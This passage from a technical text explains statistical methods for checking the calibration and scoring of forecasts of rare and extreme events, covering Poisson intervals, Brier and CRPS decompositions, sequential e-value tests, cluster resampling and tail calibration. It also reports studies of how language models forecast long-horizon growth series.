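Matsubara and colleagues propose a different measure, the *test-based calibration error*. It statistically tests whether the outcomes in each forecast's group are plausible at the stated probability, and reports the percentage of forecasts that fail. If ten of 1,000 events happen, a system that always states 1% scores 0 and one that always states 0.1% scores 100, which describes the two systems much better. But forecasts can also pass because there is too little evidence against them. If none of the 1,000 events happens, stated probabilities of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in a billion both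 pass.

### Expected and observed events

A better procedure keeps the counts in view:

1. Group the forecasts by order of magnitude, such as 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, with boundaries fixed before the outcomes are known.
2. Add up the stated probabilities in each group. The total is the number of events to expect if the forecasts are right.
3. Count the events that happened.
4. Calculate an exact 95% interval for the true mean, which is the average count that such a set of questions would produce, and divide it by the expected number.

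The second step works for any mixture of probabilities. For example, a thousand forecasts of 0.2% and two thousand of 0.4% give an expected 2 + 8 = 10 events.

If the events are rare and independent, their count very nearly follows a Poisson distribution, which depends only on the mean. Epidemiologists use it to compare the deaths in a group with the number expected from national death rates. Ahn and Jeong (2015), in *Correction*, give the equations they used for Korean emergency responders. For an observed count x, the limits of the interval are the means μ_L and μ_U that satisfy:

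P(count ≥ x, if the mean is μ_L) = 2.5%

P(count ≤ x, if the mean is μ_U) = 2.5%

Suppose the forecasts imply ten events and three happen. The interval for the true mean runs from 0.6 to 8.8, so the ratio of true to stated probability lies between 0.06 and 0.88. The forecasts were too high on average, but the excess could be anywhere from 14% to a factor of 16. If the forecasts were right, the probability of three or fewer events would be 0.010.

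The usual normal approximation fails here because it gives an interval from −0.4 to 6.4, and the number of events cannot be negative. *Using Re-Sampling Methods in Mortality Studies* recommends the approximation only when a group has at least about five observed deaths and about five expected deaths.

The table applies the procedure to an invented system with 20,000 forecasts.

| Stated probability | Forecasts | Expected events | Observed events | 95% interval for true mean | Ratio to expected |
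|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1,000 | 30 | 27 | 17.8 to 39.3 | 0.59 to 1.31 |
| 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 3,000 | 10 | 3 | 0.6 to 8.8 | 0.06 to 0.88 |
| 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 6,000 | 2 | 6 | 2.2 to 13.1 | 1.1 to 6.5 |
| Below 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 to 3.7 | 0 to 12 |
| All | 20,000 | 42.3 | 36 | 25.2 to 49.8 | 0.60 to 1.18 |

The totals agree well, and an ECE with ten equal-width groups would be 0.0003. The two middle rows look much worse. The system's average forecast was about 1 in 300 in one and 1 in 3,000 in the other, but the event happened 1 time in 1,000 in both. The tenfold difference between these forecasts may have no basis.

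This table alone is not enough to support that conclusion, because the evaluator is checking four groups and each has its own chance of a false alarm. A cautious evaluator would divide the 5% error rate by four and use 98.75% intervals. The upper limit for three events then rises from 8.8 to 10.7, so the interval includes the expected ten. The interval for six events also widens enough to include two.

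The older *Hosmer–Lemeshow test* also compares observed and expected counts. It squares the gap in each group, divides by the expected count and adds up the results. The total approximately follows a known distribution only if all the expected counts are large enough, as *Goodness-of-Fit Tests and Calibration Machine-Learning Algorithms for Logistic Regression with Sparse Data* (2026) points out. If a group has 0.01 expected events and one happens, the group adds 98 to the total. According to the standard tables, a value that high is practically impossible, although it should occur about once in a hundred tests.

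### How many events are enough

How often the test detects miscalibration depends on the size of the error. If the forecasts imply one event and the true mean is ten, the 95% interval excludes one about 99% of the time. If they imply ten events and the true mean is one, the interval excludes ten about 98% of the time. Smaller errors are much harder to detect. With ten expected events, the test detects a true mean of 20 about 70% of the time and a true mean of five only 27% of the time.

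Medical statisticians, who need to know whether a patient's risk is 10% or 12%, ask for far more events. Collins, Ogundimu and Altman (2015), in *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model*, recommend at least 100 and ideally 200 or more. If 100 events are expected and 100 happen, the ratio lies between about 0.81 and 1.22. Collecting 100 events takes about 100,000 questions if each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing one, so evaluators of rare outcomes can usually detect only severalfold or larger errors.

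### When no event happens

If forecasts imply E expected events, the chance that none happens is e^(−E). When none happens, the equations above give an upper limit of 3.7 for the true mean. An evaluator who wants only an upper limit can put the whole 5% error in one tail, which lowers the limit to 3.0. This is the 3/n rule from the section on assembling questions, expressed as a count of events instead of a rate.

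For 1,000 forecasts with no events, the conclusion therefore depends entirely on what the system stated:

| Stated probability | Expected events | Chance of no events if the forecasts are right | Upper limit for true probability, relative to stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10 | 0.00004 | 0.3 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 | 0.37 | 3 |
| 1 in a million | 0.001 | 0.999 | 3,000 |

The forecasts of 1 in 100 were too high by a factor of at least about three. The forecasts of 1 in 1,000 passed a weak test. The forecasts of 1 in a million have the best ECE of the three, 0.000001, but their test result is almost worthless because the true probability could be thousands of times higher.

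Forecasts of exactly zero need a group of their own. They add nothing to the expected count, and a single event refutes them.

### Splitting the Brier score

In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy split the Brier score into three parts. Sort the forecasts into groups that share the same stated probability. For group k, let w_k be its share of all forecasts, q_k the stated probability and f_k the frequency with which the events happened. Let f be the base rate. As *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) shows step by step, the average Brier score within a group is:

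(q_k − f_k)² + f_k(1 − f_k)

The average of the last term over all groups equals f(1 − f) minus the spread of the group frequencies around the base rate. So:

Brier score = Σ w_k(q_k − f_k)² − Σ w_k(f_k − f)² + f(1 − f)

The three terms are *reliability*, *resolution* and *uncertainty*. Reliability is a penalty for miscalibration, so a lower value is better despite the name. Resolution is a credit for separating questions with different event frequencies. Uncertainty depends only on the base rate and equals the score of a system that always states the base rate. In Li and colleagues' Polymarket test, the constant forecast's score of 0.216 was the uncertainty term, and models beat it when their resolution exceeded their reliability penalty.

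The earlier example had 1,000 shaky banks with a 0.91% chance of failing and 9,000 sound ones with a 0.01% chance. The table gives the long-run value of each part.

| What the system states | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% for every bank | 0 | 0 | 0.000999 | 0.000999 |
| The true probabilities | 0 | 0.0000073 | 0.000999 | 0.000992 |
| A tenth of the true probabilities | 0.0000067 | 0.0000073 | 0.000999 | 0.000998 |
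| 90% for shaky banks, 10% for sound ones | 0.0884 | 0.0000073 | 0.000999 | 0.0893 |

When events are rare, the uncertainty term of the Brier score shrinks to roughly the base rate, and the resolution term can't exceed it. The reliability term squares the gap between forecast and observed frequencies, so a tenfold underestimate adds little to it, and it doesn't show whether the forecasts were too high or too low. Thorarinsdottir and Schuhen (2017), in *Verification*, warn that average scores can hide the direction of a bias.

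A few more or fewer events can change the scores by more than these differences. If six shaky banks and one sound one fail, the measured resolution is 0.0000031. If twelve shaky banks fail instead of six, it is 0.0000127, about four times as high, though both outcomes are quite ordinary. If no bank fails, resolution and uncertainty are both zero, and the whole Brier score counts as miscalibration, even for a system that stated the true probabilities. *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (Siegert, 2013) derives approximate margins of error for all three parts and finds that correcting the bias in the estimates makes them more variable.

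The same split works for the log score, which suits rare events better. In the bank example, stating a tenth of the true probabilities gives a miscalibration penalty of about 18% of the uncertainty term under the log score, instead of 0.7%.

### Reliability diagrams without arbitrary groups

A *reliability diagram* plots the observed frequency of events against the stated probability, so a calibrated system's points should lie near the diagonal. Most AI systems state many different probabilities, so the analyst has to group them. In *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (2020), Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan plotted 86 daily rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger, using 9, 10 and 11 groups, and got three drastically different diagrams.

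*Isotonic regression* finds the best-fitting curve that never falls as the stated probability rises. The method sorts the forecasts from lowest to highest and starts with each outcome (0 or 1) as its own group. Whenever a group has a higher frequency than the next one up, it merges the two and averages their outcomes, until the frequencies never fall. Each flat stretch of the finished curve is one group, so the analyst doesn't have to choose the groups.

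Suppose only three of 10,000 forecast events occur, and when the forecasts are ranked from lowest to highest stated probability, those three are numbers 4,001, 9,001 and 9,801. The fitted frequency is 0 for the first 4,000 forecasts, 1 in 5,000 for the next 5,000, 1 in 800 for the next 800 and 1 in 200 for the last 200. Each level above zero depends on a single event. In general, the curve can have at most one more level than the number of events that occurred. This limit is useful, but it also means that one different outcome can change much of the curve.

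Dimitriadis and colleagues add *consistency bands* to show how much of the curve's shape could be luck. They repeatedly draw random outcomes from the stated probabilities, refit the curve each time, and shade the range that contains, say, 90% of the fitted values. Curves need these bands even when events are common. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)* simulated 100 samples of 100 COVID-19 patients, with about 43 events in each, assuming the predictions were exactly right. The curves still scattered around the diagonal. For rare events, both axes should be logarithmic so that the interesting forecasts don't all crowd into one corner, and fitted frequencies of zero should be marked separately.

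The fitted curve also gives a version of Murphy's split that works for any proper scoring rule. Dimitriadis and colleagues measure miscalibration by replacing each forecast with its fitted frequency and calculating how much the score improves. In Niamey, the European weather centre's forecasts had a Brier score of 0.266, worse than the 0.244 for always forecasting the base rate. Their ability to discriminate between wet and dry days lowered the score by 0.044, but miscalibration raised it by 0.066. With very few events, the curve fits some of the noise, so even a calibrated system will usually appear slightly miscalibrated.

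### Checking the results as they arrive

An evaluator will want to check calibration before all the forecasts have resolved, but ordinary tests don't allow this. Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel (2021), in *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration*, describe a weather forecaster who plans a one-year test but notices a strong bias after six months. If she stops and tests then, her p-value is invalid because the data influenced the sample size. If she waits until the end of the year, a later bias in the opposite direction may cancel the first.

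They use *e-values* instead, which work like the winnings of a sceptic who bets against the forecasts. Their tests are for forecasts of whole distributions, such as rainfall amounts. Henzi, Puke and colleagues (2022), in *A safe Hosmer-Lemeshow test*, give a version for yes/no events. The sceptic starts with 1 unit of money and chooses a rival probability b for each event before it resolves. If the system stated q, the money is multiplied by:

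b/q if the event happens

(1 − b)/(1 − q) if it does not

If q is right, the average multiplier is b + (1 − b) = 1, so the sceptic can't expect to make money. The chance that the total ever reaches 20 is then at most 5%, however often an evaluator checks it. The evaluator can therefore reject calibration at the 5% level as soon as the total reaches 20.

Suppose a system states 0.1% each time and the sceptic bets on 1%. Each event multiplies the money by 10, and each non-event reduces it by about 0.9%. Two events within the first 179 or so questions are enough to reach 20. If the system states 1% and the sceptic bets on 0.1%, the money reaches 20 after 332 questions without an event. A test whose size is fixed in advance needs 299, so being able to stop at any time requires only 33 more questions.

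The sceptic doesn't need to know beforehand whether the predictions are too high or too low. The average of two e-values is also an e-value, so the sceptic can bet half the money on a higher probability and half on a lower one. Henzi and colleagues choose these rival probabilities by isotonic regression on earlier outcomes. In their simulations, the new test detected miscalibration less often than the classical one. But on credit card defaults in Taiwan, the classical test gave p-values from 0 to 0.91 for the same predictions, depending on how they were grouped, so an analyst could have chosen a grouping that rejected calibration or one that didn't.

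Overlapping questions are the main practical difficulty for AI forecasts. The guarantee requires each stated probability to be right given all the earlier outcomes. A system that makes all its forecasts in January can't account for a bank failure in March, even if that failure makes others more likely. *Assessing the calibration of multivariate probabilistic forecasts* (2023) gives a stricter threshold for regular forecasts whose outcomes arrive several steps later, about 125 instead of 20 at ten steps.

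### When one shock decides many questions

The intervals above also assume that failures are independent. Suppose 10,000 banks are spread evenly over 100 regions, and each region has a 1% chance of a crisis in which every bank there has a 10% chance of failing. Banks fail only in a crisis. Each bank then has a 0.1% chance of failing, so a system that states 0.1% for every bank is calibrated and implies ten expected failures.

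There is a 37% chance that no region has a crisis, in which case no bank fails. If banks failed independently, the chance of no failures would be less than 1 in 20,000. Each crisis brings about ten failures. The exact 95% interval contains the correct expected total of ten failures only about 42% of the time, so an evaluator who relies on it will wrongly reject a calibrated system more than half the time.

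*Resampling by cluster* gives a more realistic interval. The evaluator first groups questions that share a likely cause into clusters, preferably before any of them resolve. If the banks are grouped into 100 regions, a computer draws 100 regions at random, allowing repeats, and includes all the banks in a region each time it is drawn. It calculates the ratio of observed to expected events and repeats this thousands of times. The interval spans the middle 95% of the ratios.

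If ten banks fail, all in one region, and the evaluator resamples by region, some draws will miss that region and others will include it two or three times. The interval for the number of failures then runs from 0 to 30, compared with 4.8 to 18.4 if the evaluator treats the banks as independent. Medical researchers have the same problem with relatives, so *Longevity Relatives Count score identifies heritable longevity carriers* compares exact intervals with resampled ones for family data.

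Forecasting studies don't always resample linked questions together. Li and colleagues calculated their intervals by resampling individual markets 10,000 times. This is reasonable if few of their 3,000 markets are closely linked, but would be a poor choice for a set like Prophet Arena's, where dozens of questions can concern the same event.

Resampling can't make up for a lack of events, though. If no bank fails, every draw contains zero failures and the interval has no width. The evaluator then has to apply the 3/n rule to clusters. If none of a hundred independent regions has a failure, the upper bound on the chance that a region has any failures is about 3%. To test a system against that bound, the evaluator also needs its estimate of the chance that at least one bank in a region will fail, which can't be calculated from its estimates for single banks alone. If a single global crisis could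 affect every region, there is effectively only one cluster, and no statistical method can provide a useful interval.

### What to report

For each order of magnitude, a report should give the number of forecasts, the numbers of expected and observed events, and the interval for their ratio. It should also give the number of clusters and how many contained an event. An entry might read, "The system's 3,000 forecasts between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 implied ten events. Three happened, each in a different cluster. The ratio was 0.3, with a 95% interval of 0.06 to 0.88." If several events share a cluster, the interval should come from resampling.

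The report can list each event with the probability the system gave it, so readers can see whether a ratio depends on one surprising case. It should also include the numbers of forecasts of zero, forecasts at the floor and unresolved questions, as well as when the evaluator chose the groups and whether anyone checked the results early.

A report of a passing result should also state which errors the test could have detected. With 3,000 independent forecasts of 1 in 10,000, the 95% interval would reveal a tenfold underestimate only about 58% of the time and would never reveal a tenfold overestimate. Evaluators should publish every forecast with its outcome and cluster so that others can add their own counts, since pooling may be the only way to collect enough events to test probabilities that small.

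## Scoring forecasts of how large an extreme outcome will be

Many rare outcomes are defined by their size. The question "Will there be more than 500 measles cases this season?" has the same answer whether there are 5,000 cases or 50,000. It can't separate a system that expects 1,000 cases in a bad season from one that expects 10,000, although a hospital would prepare very differently for those two numbers. To grade that difference, an evaluator has to ask each system for a probability distribution over the number of cases and score the whole distribution.

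### From one threshold to all of them

Systems usually state a distribution as a few *quantiles*, values that the outcome should stay below with a given probability. A system whose 90th percentile is 1,000 cases gives a 10% chance to more than 1,000. The *pinball loss* grades one quantile. For a stated value q at level τ (0.9 for the 90th percentile) and an outcome y:

Pinball loss = τ(y − q) if y is at least q, and (1 − τ)(q − y) if y is below q

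If the reported 90th percentile, q, is 1,000 cases, an outcome of 1,500 gets a penalty of 0.9 × 500 = 450, and an outcome of 500 gets a penalty of 0.1 × 500 = 50. Forecasters minimize their expected penalty by reporting the 90th percentile they actually believe. Raising q by one case adds 0.1 to the penalty when the outcome falls below q and subtracts 0.9 when it lands above, so the expected increase and decrease balance when the outcome has a 90% chance of falling below q.

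The *continuous ranked probability score* (CRPS) grades the whole distribution. Write F(z) for the stated probability that the outcome is at most z, and let 1[y ≤ z] be 1 if the outcome was at most z and 0 otherwise. Then:

CRPS = ∫ (F(z) − 1[y ≤ z])² dz

The squared term is the Brier score for the yes/no question of whether the outcome is at most z, so the CRPS adds up Brier scores over every possible threshold. It also equals twice the average pinball loss over all quantile levels. The CRPS is in the units of the outcome, such as cases, and for a forecast of a single number it equals the absolute difference between the forecast and the outcome.

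Suppose two systems both forecast a 90% chance that there will be 100 cases. System A puts the other 10% on 1,000 cases, and system B puts it on 10,000.

| Cases that occur | Brier score at 500 cases, either system | CRPS, system A | CRPS, system B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01 | 9 | 99 |
| 1,000 | 0.81 | 729 | 819 |
| 10,000 | 0.81 | 9,729 | 8,019 |

At the 500-case threshold, the systems get the same score whatever happens. The CRPS separates them even when only 100 cases occur. System B gave a 10% chance of reaching each threshold up to 10,000, so the CRPS penalizes it 0.01 for each case between 100 and 10,000.

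The CRPS, like the Brier score, also barely penalizes errors in small probabilities. If G is the true distribution, the expected extra loss for stating F instead is ∫ (F(z) − G(z))² dz. A tenfold error in a very small probability therefore adds little to this loss unless it extends over a very wide range of outcomes.

### More capable models, worse long-range forecasts

Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) found in *Is Capability a Liability?* that the choice between these scores can reverse a conclusion about AI progress. They tested 29 language models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Claude Opus 4.6, and ranked them by the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. They then calculated the rank correlation between capability and forecast accuracy, which is positive if more capable models forecast better and negative if they forecast worse.

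*ForecastBench-Sim* (2026) presents a benchmark whose first test used games of Freeciv, an open-source strategy game in which civilisations grow, trade and fight. AI players run each game, the benchmark freezes it at some turn, and a model reads a report of about 350 lines on the state of the world. The model then forecasts six quantities, such as a civilisation's treasury, population or number of cities, by giving five quantiles for each, from the 10th to the 90th percentile. The evaluator can also alter a saved game and run both versions to test forecasts of an intervention's effects.

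At the shortest of seven forecast horizons, more capable models had better continuous ranked probability scores (CRPS), with a correlation of 0.67 between capability and performance. At the longest horizon, they did worse, with a correlation of −0.42. On yes/no questions about the same worlds, more capable models did better, with a correlation of 0.45.

The wording of the questions doesn't explain the reversal. Merrill and his co-authors also converted the quantile forecasts into probabilities of exceeding the median outcome. For the four quantities that often shrink during a game, the Brier scores of these probabilities gave a correlation of 0.50, while the CRPS of the same forecasts gave −0.51.

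To find the cause, they generated 50 synthetic epidemics. In each, infections grew exponentially until a public health measure cut transmission and cases fell. The models saw the first 60 days, all before the intervention, as a bare list of numbers, and forecast up to 210 days ahead. The control series grew linearly before a similar crash. More capable models did worse on the epidemics but better on the control, even when the control series never recovered from its drop (0.70). More capable models therefore seem to do worse only when growth accelerates before a crash.

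The real series were COVID-19 cases in 60 countries, house prices in 19 US metropolitan areas from the end of 2005, 12 episodes of hyperinflation, and 1,339 measles seasons in US states between 1928 and 1962. The table gives the correlations between capability and CRPS performance.

| Series | Horizon | Correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeciv worlds | Longest of seven | −0.42 | −0.72 to −0.02 |
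| Synthetic epidemics | Up to 210 days | −0.62 | −0.83 to −0.26 |
| Straight-line control | Up to 210 days | 0.61 | 0.30 to 0.82 |
| Measles | 2 weeks | 0.64 | 0.33 to 0.85 |
| Measles | 16 weeks | −0.42 | −0.70 to −0.03 |
| Measles | 20 weeks | −0.41 | −0.69 to −0.03 |
| COVID-19 | 30 to 210 days | −0.54 | −0.78 to −0.19 |
| House prices | 36 months | −0.67 | −0.82 to −0.40 |
| Hyperinflation | 12 to 48 months | −0.59 | −0.82 to −0.25 |

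Influenza, which rises less explosively, showed no reversal. The correlation was 0.14 for modern US data and 0.22 for historical epidemics, and neither differed clearly from zero.

The effect comes mainly from the upper quantile. For the Freeciv quantities that often shrink, the correlation between capability and pinball performance at the 90th percentile fell from 0.78 at the shortest horizon to −0.57 at the longest. On measles, it fell from 0.63 at two weeks to −0.44 at 16 weeks. The correlation at the 10th percentile changed comparatively little. More capable models detect accelerating growth and extend it further, which raises their upper quantiles and worsens their scores when growth stops.

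A smaller experiment compared Meta's Llama 3.1 models with 70 billion and 405 billion parameters, each before and after the *post-training* that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. On 100 synthetic epidemics at 210 days, post-training made the CRPS at least ten times worse in 41% of cases for the smaller model and 63% for the larger. It never made the CRPS that much worse on the straight-line series. Even with the most extreme results removed, the larger post-trained model's average CRPS was about 3.6 × 10¹⁶ infections, in simulated populations of at most a million people. The model's input did not identify the numbers as infections, so it gave no indication that such values were impossible.

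### How far the result reaches

The study covers only moderately extreme values. A system whose 90th percentile is 5,000 cases could give 50,000 cases a chance of 1 in 20 or 1 in 20,000, and the study did not ask the models for that probability. The same pinball loss can score forecasts of the 99.9th percentile, but an outcome should exceed that value only once in a thousand forecasts, so even the 1,339 measles seasons would include only one or two such outcomes if the system were perfectly calibrated.

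In the 16-week measles forecasts, outcomes exceeded the average model's 90th percentile 79% of the time, when they should have done so 10% of the time. The typical upper quantile was therefore far too low. On the Freeciv quantities, outcomes exceeded the 90th percentile 39% of the time. The more capable models came closer to the right frequency on both measles (a correlation of 0.54) and Freeciv, so it would be wrong to conclude that they generally exaggerated. Merrill and colleagues attribute the worse CRPS to overshooting in routine seasons. But with most outcomes above the upper quantile, a minority of very large overshoots seems more likely to have dominated the averages. Some models had an average CRPS above 100,000 on measles, while the best had about 400.

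The Brier scores support the same conclusion. For measles at 16 weeks, the researchers tried nine thresholds, from a level that 90% of outcomes exceeded to one that only 10% exceeded. More capable models did better at all nine, with correlations between 0.28 and 0.55. Since the CRPS is the sum of Brier scores over all thresholds, most of the damage to these models' CRPS must come from thresholds higher than nearly all the outcomes. The paper recommends either a score that covers the whole distribution or Brier scores at several high thresholds. With the second option, an evaluator would need thresholds well above the 90th percentile of outcomes to see the effect.

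Naming the subject in the prompt sometimes removed the negative correlation. When the prompt gave the country and start date of a COVID-19 series, the correlation went from −0.49 to 0.39. It also rose by 0.86 for house prices, 0.36 for measles and 0.24 for the synthetic epidemics, but didn't change for hyperinflation. Four models asked directly about the hyperinflation episodes recognised the crisis in 46 of 48 answers, so lack of knowledge doesn't explain the exception. In one forecast for Brazil, Claude Opus 4.6 mentioned that a currency reform might end the inflation, but still followed the trend and gave a median about seven million times too high. A general reminder that the trend might not continue made no useful difference on COVID-19 or hyperinflation.

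Limited reasoning probably doesn't explain the result, although the researchers also set reasoning to the minimum for the epidemic, housing and inflation series. Among the 11 models that reasoned by default in the Freeciv test, the correlation was −0.56, though with so few models this could be chance (p = 0.073). In a smaller measles test, turning on extended reasoning for three of the most capable models changed the correlations by less than 0.03 at long horizons.

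A more serious concern is that the researchers chose the COVID-19, housing and hyperinflation series because growth had already broken. This is a version of the forecaster's dilemma, and it counts against any system that gives substantial probability to continued growth. The Freeciv and measles tests avoid this problem, but their intervals only just exclude zero. Those intervals reflect only the choice of models, and would be wider if they included chance variation in which 55 game worlds or which measles epidemics occurred. Some models are also closely related, and leaving out the three from Mistral weakens the 16-week measles correlation from −0.40 to −0.20. Keeping only the most capable model from each of 16 release families strengthens it to −0.53, so the direction of the correlation looks fairly reliable, though its size does not.

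### Putting weight on the extremes

An evaluator who cares mainly about large outcomes can give high thresholds more weight. The *threshold-weighted CRPS* multiplies the Brier score at each threshold by a weight w(z), fixed in advance:

Threshold-weighted CRPS = ∫ (F(z) − 1[y ≤ z])² w(z) dz

The weighted score remains proper because forecasters get the best expected Brier score at every threshold by reporting the probability they believe, and multiplying each Brier score by a fixed positive number can't change that. The weight must depend on the threshold but not on the outcome, because weighting by outcome brings back the forecaster's dilemma.

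The simplest w(z) is 1 above some cutoff and 0 below it. With a cutoff of 500 in the earlier example, an outcome of 100 cases gives system A a penalty of 5 and system B a penalty of 95. The score does not depend on how either system divides its probability below 500, so it is proper but no longer strictly proper. Adding the ordinary CRPS makes it strictly proper again.

*Weighted verification tools to evaluate univariate and multivariate forecasts for high-impact weather* (Allen, Bhend and colleagues, 2022) compares the threshold-weighted score with another proper score, which uses only the part of the forecast above the threshold and applies only when the outcome lands there. This second score evaluates only the forecast of how severe an extreme event will be, so a system that gives such events a 1% chance scores the same as one that gives them 50% if they agree on the likely sizes. The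 threshold-weighted score evaluates both the chance and the size, and the paper recommends it or a closely related score.

Weights can also reduce the influence of extreme values. Setting w(z) to 1/z has the same effect as scoring the logarithm of the number of cases, so the range from 100 to 1,000 counts as much as the range from 1,000 to 10,000. If 100 cases occur, system B's penalty is then twice system A's instead of 11 times. Scoring the measles and hyperinflation forecasts this way would show how much of the reversal depends on measuring very large overshoots in raw units. Merrill and his co-authors use the CRPS because it is sensitive to such overshoots, which is reasonable if the harm from an error grows in proportion to its size.

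### Why a good average score can hide a bad tail

No choice of weights solves the problem completely. Brehmer and Strokorb (2019) proved in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties* that an expected score can't reliably identify how heavy a distribution's tail is, meaning how slowly probability falls as outcomes get larger.

A mixture of two distributions shows why. Suppose losses usually follow a light-tailed distribution, in which huge values are practically impossible, but with some small probability follow a heavy-tailed one. However small that probability is, the very largest losses come from the heavy part, so "heavy" correctly describes the tail of the mixture. But an expected score averages over all losses. As the heavy part becomes rarer, each answer's expected score approaches its value under the light-tailed distribution alone, where "light" is correct and scores better.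 When the heavy part is rare enough, "light" therefore scores at least as well as "heavy", even though "heavy" is still the correct answer.

Asking for the entire distribution doesn't avoid this. Let G be the true distribution, H one with a much heavier tail, and let a system state a mixture of them with a small share ε of H:

F = (1 − ε)G + εH

Expected extra CRPS = ε² ∫ (H(z) − G(z))² dz

With ε at 1 in 10,000, the penalty is a hundred-millionth of the penalty for stating H outright. Yet nearly all of the probability that the forecast gives to large enough outcomes comes from H. Brehmer and Strokorb show that under every proper scoring rule, a forecast with arbitrarily large errors in the tail can have an expected score as close as one likes to that of the true distribution. A strictly proper rule still gives the true distribution the best expected score.

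The theorem concerns the limit of ever larger outcomes, so it doesn't rule out scoring forecasts of a particular rare event. An evaluator can use a proper score for a forecast of the chance of more than 10,000 cases, or for a forecast of the 99.9th percentile. The average loss in the worst 1% of cases, which banks call expected shortfall, has no scoring function of its own, but an evaluator can score it jointly with the quantile where that worst 1% begins. *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), a paper on AI models that predict distributions from tables of data, points out that the shortage of data remains an obstacle even then.

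### Calibration in the tail

*Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (Allen, Koh and colleagues, 2025) extends the negative result to evaluations that combine several scoring rules, then proposes checking calibration directly. The ordinary way to check calibration for a whole distribution is to compute F(y) for each forecast, which is the stated probability of an outcome no larger than the one that occurred. If the forecasts are calibrated in this sense, 10% of these values are below 0.1, half are below 0.5, and so on.

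*Tail calibration* applies the idea above a high threshold t, and has two parts. The number of outcomes above t should match the sum of the stated probabilities of exceeding it, which is the comparison of observed and expected events from the previous section. And among the outcomes that do exceed t, these values should be spread evenly between 0 and 1:

v = (F(y) − F(t)) / (1 − F(t))

Here v is the stated probability, given that the outcome exceeds t, that it is no larger than y. The diagnostic plot combines both parts in one curve. For each u between 0 and 1, it shows:

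R(u) = number of exceedances with v at most u / sum of the stated probabilities of exceeding t

A good forecaster's curve stays near the diagonal, where R(u) = u. Suppose the forecasts imply 20 exceedances and 20 occur, but only four have a v of 0.5 or less. R(1) is 1 because the system predicted the right number of extreme events, but R(0.5) is 0.2 instead of 0.5 because most of those events were larger than it predicted. Tail calibration strictly requires the curve to approach the diagonal as the threshold t rises towards the largest possible outcome, so in practice evaluators draw the curve for several thresholds.

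Ordinary calibration can hold while tail calibration fails badly. In a version of one of the paper's examples, a bank's losses are equally likely to be anywhere from $100 million to $200 million. Half the time, a system forecasts a loss equally likely to be anywhere from $0 to $200 million, and the other half of the time, anywhere from $100 million to $300 million. The two errors cancel, so F(y) is spread evenly between 0 and 1. But the true chance of a loss above $190 million is 10%, while the system gives 5% half the time and 55% the other half, an average of 30%. For losses above $199 million, the true chance is 1% and the system gives 25.5% on average.

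One study compared two ways of correcting one-day rainfall forecasts for 112 European weather stations, using 81,548 forecasts and outcomes. One method assumed that rainfall follows a logistic distribution, and the other assumed a generalised extreme value distribution, which can have a heavier tail. The logistic version had a CRPS about 1% better, but its tail was much too light. The heavier-tailed version was close to the diagonal at thresholds of 5, 10 and 15 millimetres, although a formal test still rejected its predicted sizes of exceedances at 5 and 10 millimetres. Rainfall exceeds 15 millimetres on only about one day in 200.

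Tail calibration only partly answers Brehmer and Strokorb. A calibration plot expresses tail errors as ratios, which remain visible even when average scores barely differ, and it shows whether the tail is too light or too heavy. But the plot still needs exceedances, and in the mixture above, a test would need tens of thousands of outcomes before the heavy part was likely to produce even a few. Like ordinary calibration, tail calibration does not measure discrimination, so a system that always states the long-run distribution of rainfall passes. Allen and colleagues therefore suggest grouping the cases by information available beforehand, such as the season or region, and drawing a separate curve for each group.

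### Training forecasters on the tail

Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models*, tried to correct the tail of the forecast distribution during training. They used three-day-ahead wind speed forecasts at 124 UK weather stations and defined extreme wind as anything above 12.5 metres per second, roughly the top 2.5%. They tested a simple statistical model, a neural network that outputs a bell-shaped distribution cut off at zero, and a generative network that outputs 250 possible wind speeds.

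Training the neural network 100 times with the ordinary CRPS, from different random starting points, produced versions with nearly identical scores and good overall calibration, but their tail calibration ranged from reasonable to terrible. The generative network's scores were also similar each time, but all 100 versions had tails that were too light.

The researchers then added one of two penalties to the CRPS, either the threshold-weighted CRPS above 12.5 metres per second or the average distance between the curve R(u) and the diagonal. The table shows how much each kind of miscalibration changed on new data at the same penalty setting. Negative numbers are improvements.

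| Model | Penalty | Tail miscalibration | Overall miscalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple statistical model | Threshold-weighted CRPS | −45% | +14% |
| Simple statistical model | Distance from diagonal | −65% | +187% |
| Neural network | Threshold-weighted CRPS | −49% | −10% |
| Neural network | Distance from diagonal | −2% | +16% |
| Generative network | Threshold-weighted CRPS | −49% | −1% |
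| Generative network | Distance from diagonal | −57% | +42% |

The threshold-weighted score is the safer choice. It nearly halved tail miscalibration in all three models and worsened the ordinary CRPS by no more than 0.15%. The direct penalty produced the two largest reductions in tail miscalibration, but it barely improved the neural network's and worsened the simple model's CRPS by nearly 5%. The simple model's overall miscalibration also rose by 187%, but it was small to begin with, and the improvement in the tail was larger in absolute terms.

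Wessel and colleagues also tried penalising errors in the predicted size of extreme winds but not in their predicted frequency. The models learned to reduce this penalty by moving probability above the threshold, and strongly overpredicted extreme winds.

Developers could use the same penalties to train a language model that states distributions, but they would need far more data than current forecasting sets contain. The wind models learned from 21 months of daily forecasts, which would include about 2,000 extreme winds if no observations were missing. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* used 7,076 training questions. A set of that size would have about 177 outcomes in the top 2.5% and about seven in the top 0.1%.

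## Ranking outcomes, and ranking claims against contradictions

A system can put events in the right order of likelihood even if all its probabilities are badly wrong, and sometimes the order is enough. A regulator with time to inspect 100 banks needs to know which 100 are most at risk, whatever their exact chances of failing. Part of the order also follows from logic alone, so an evaluator can check that part of the ranking without waiting to see which banks fail.

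### Counting correctly ranked pairs

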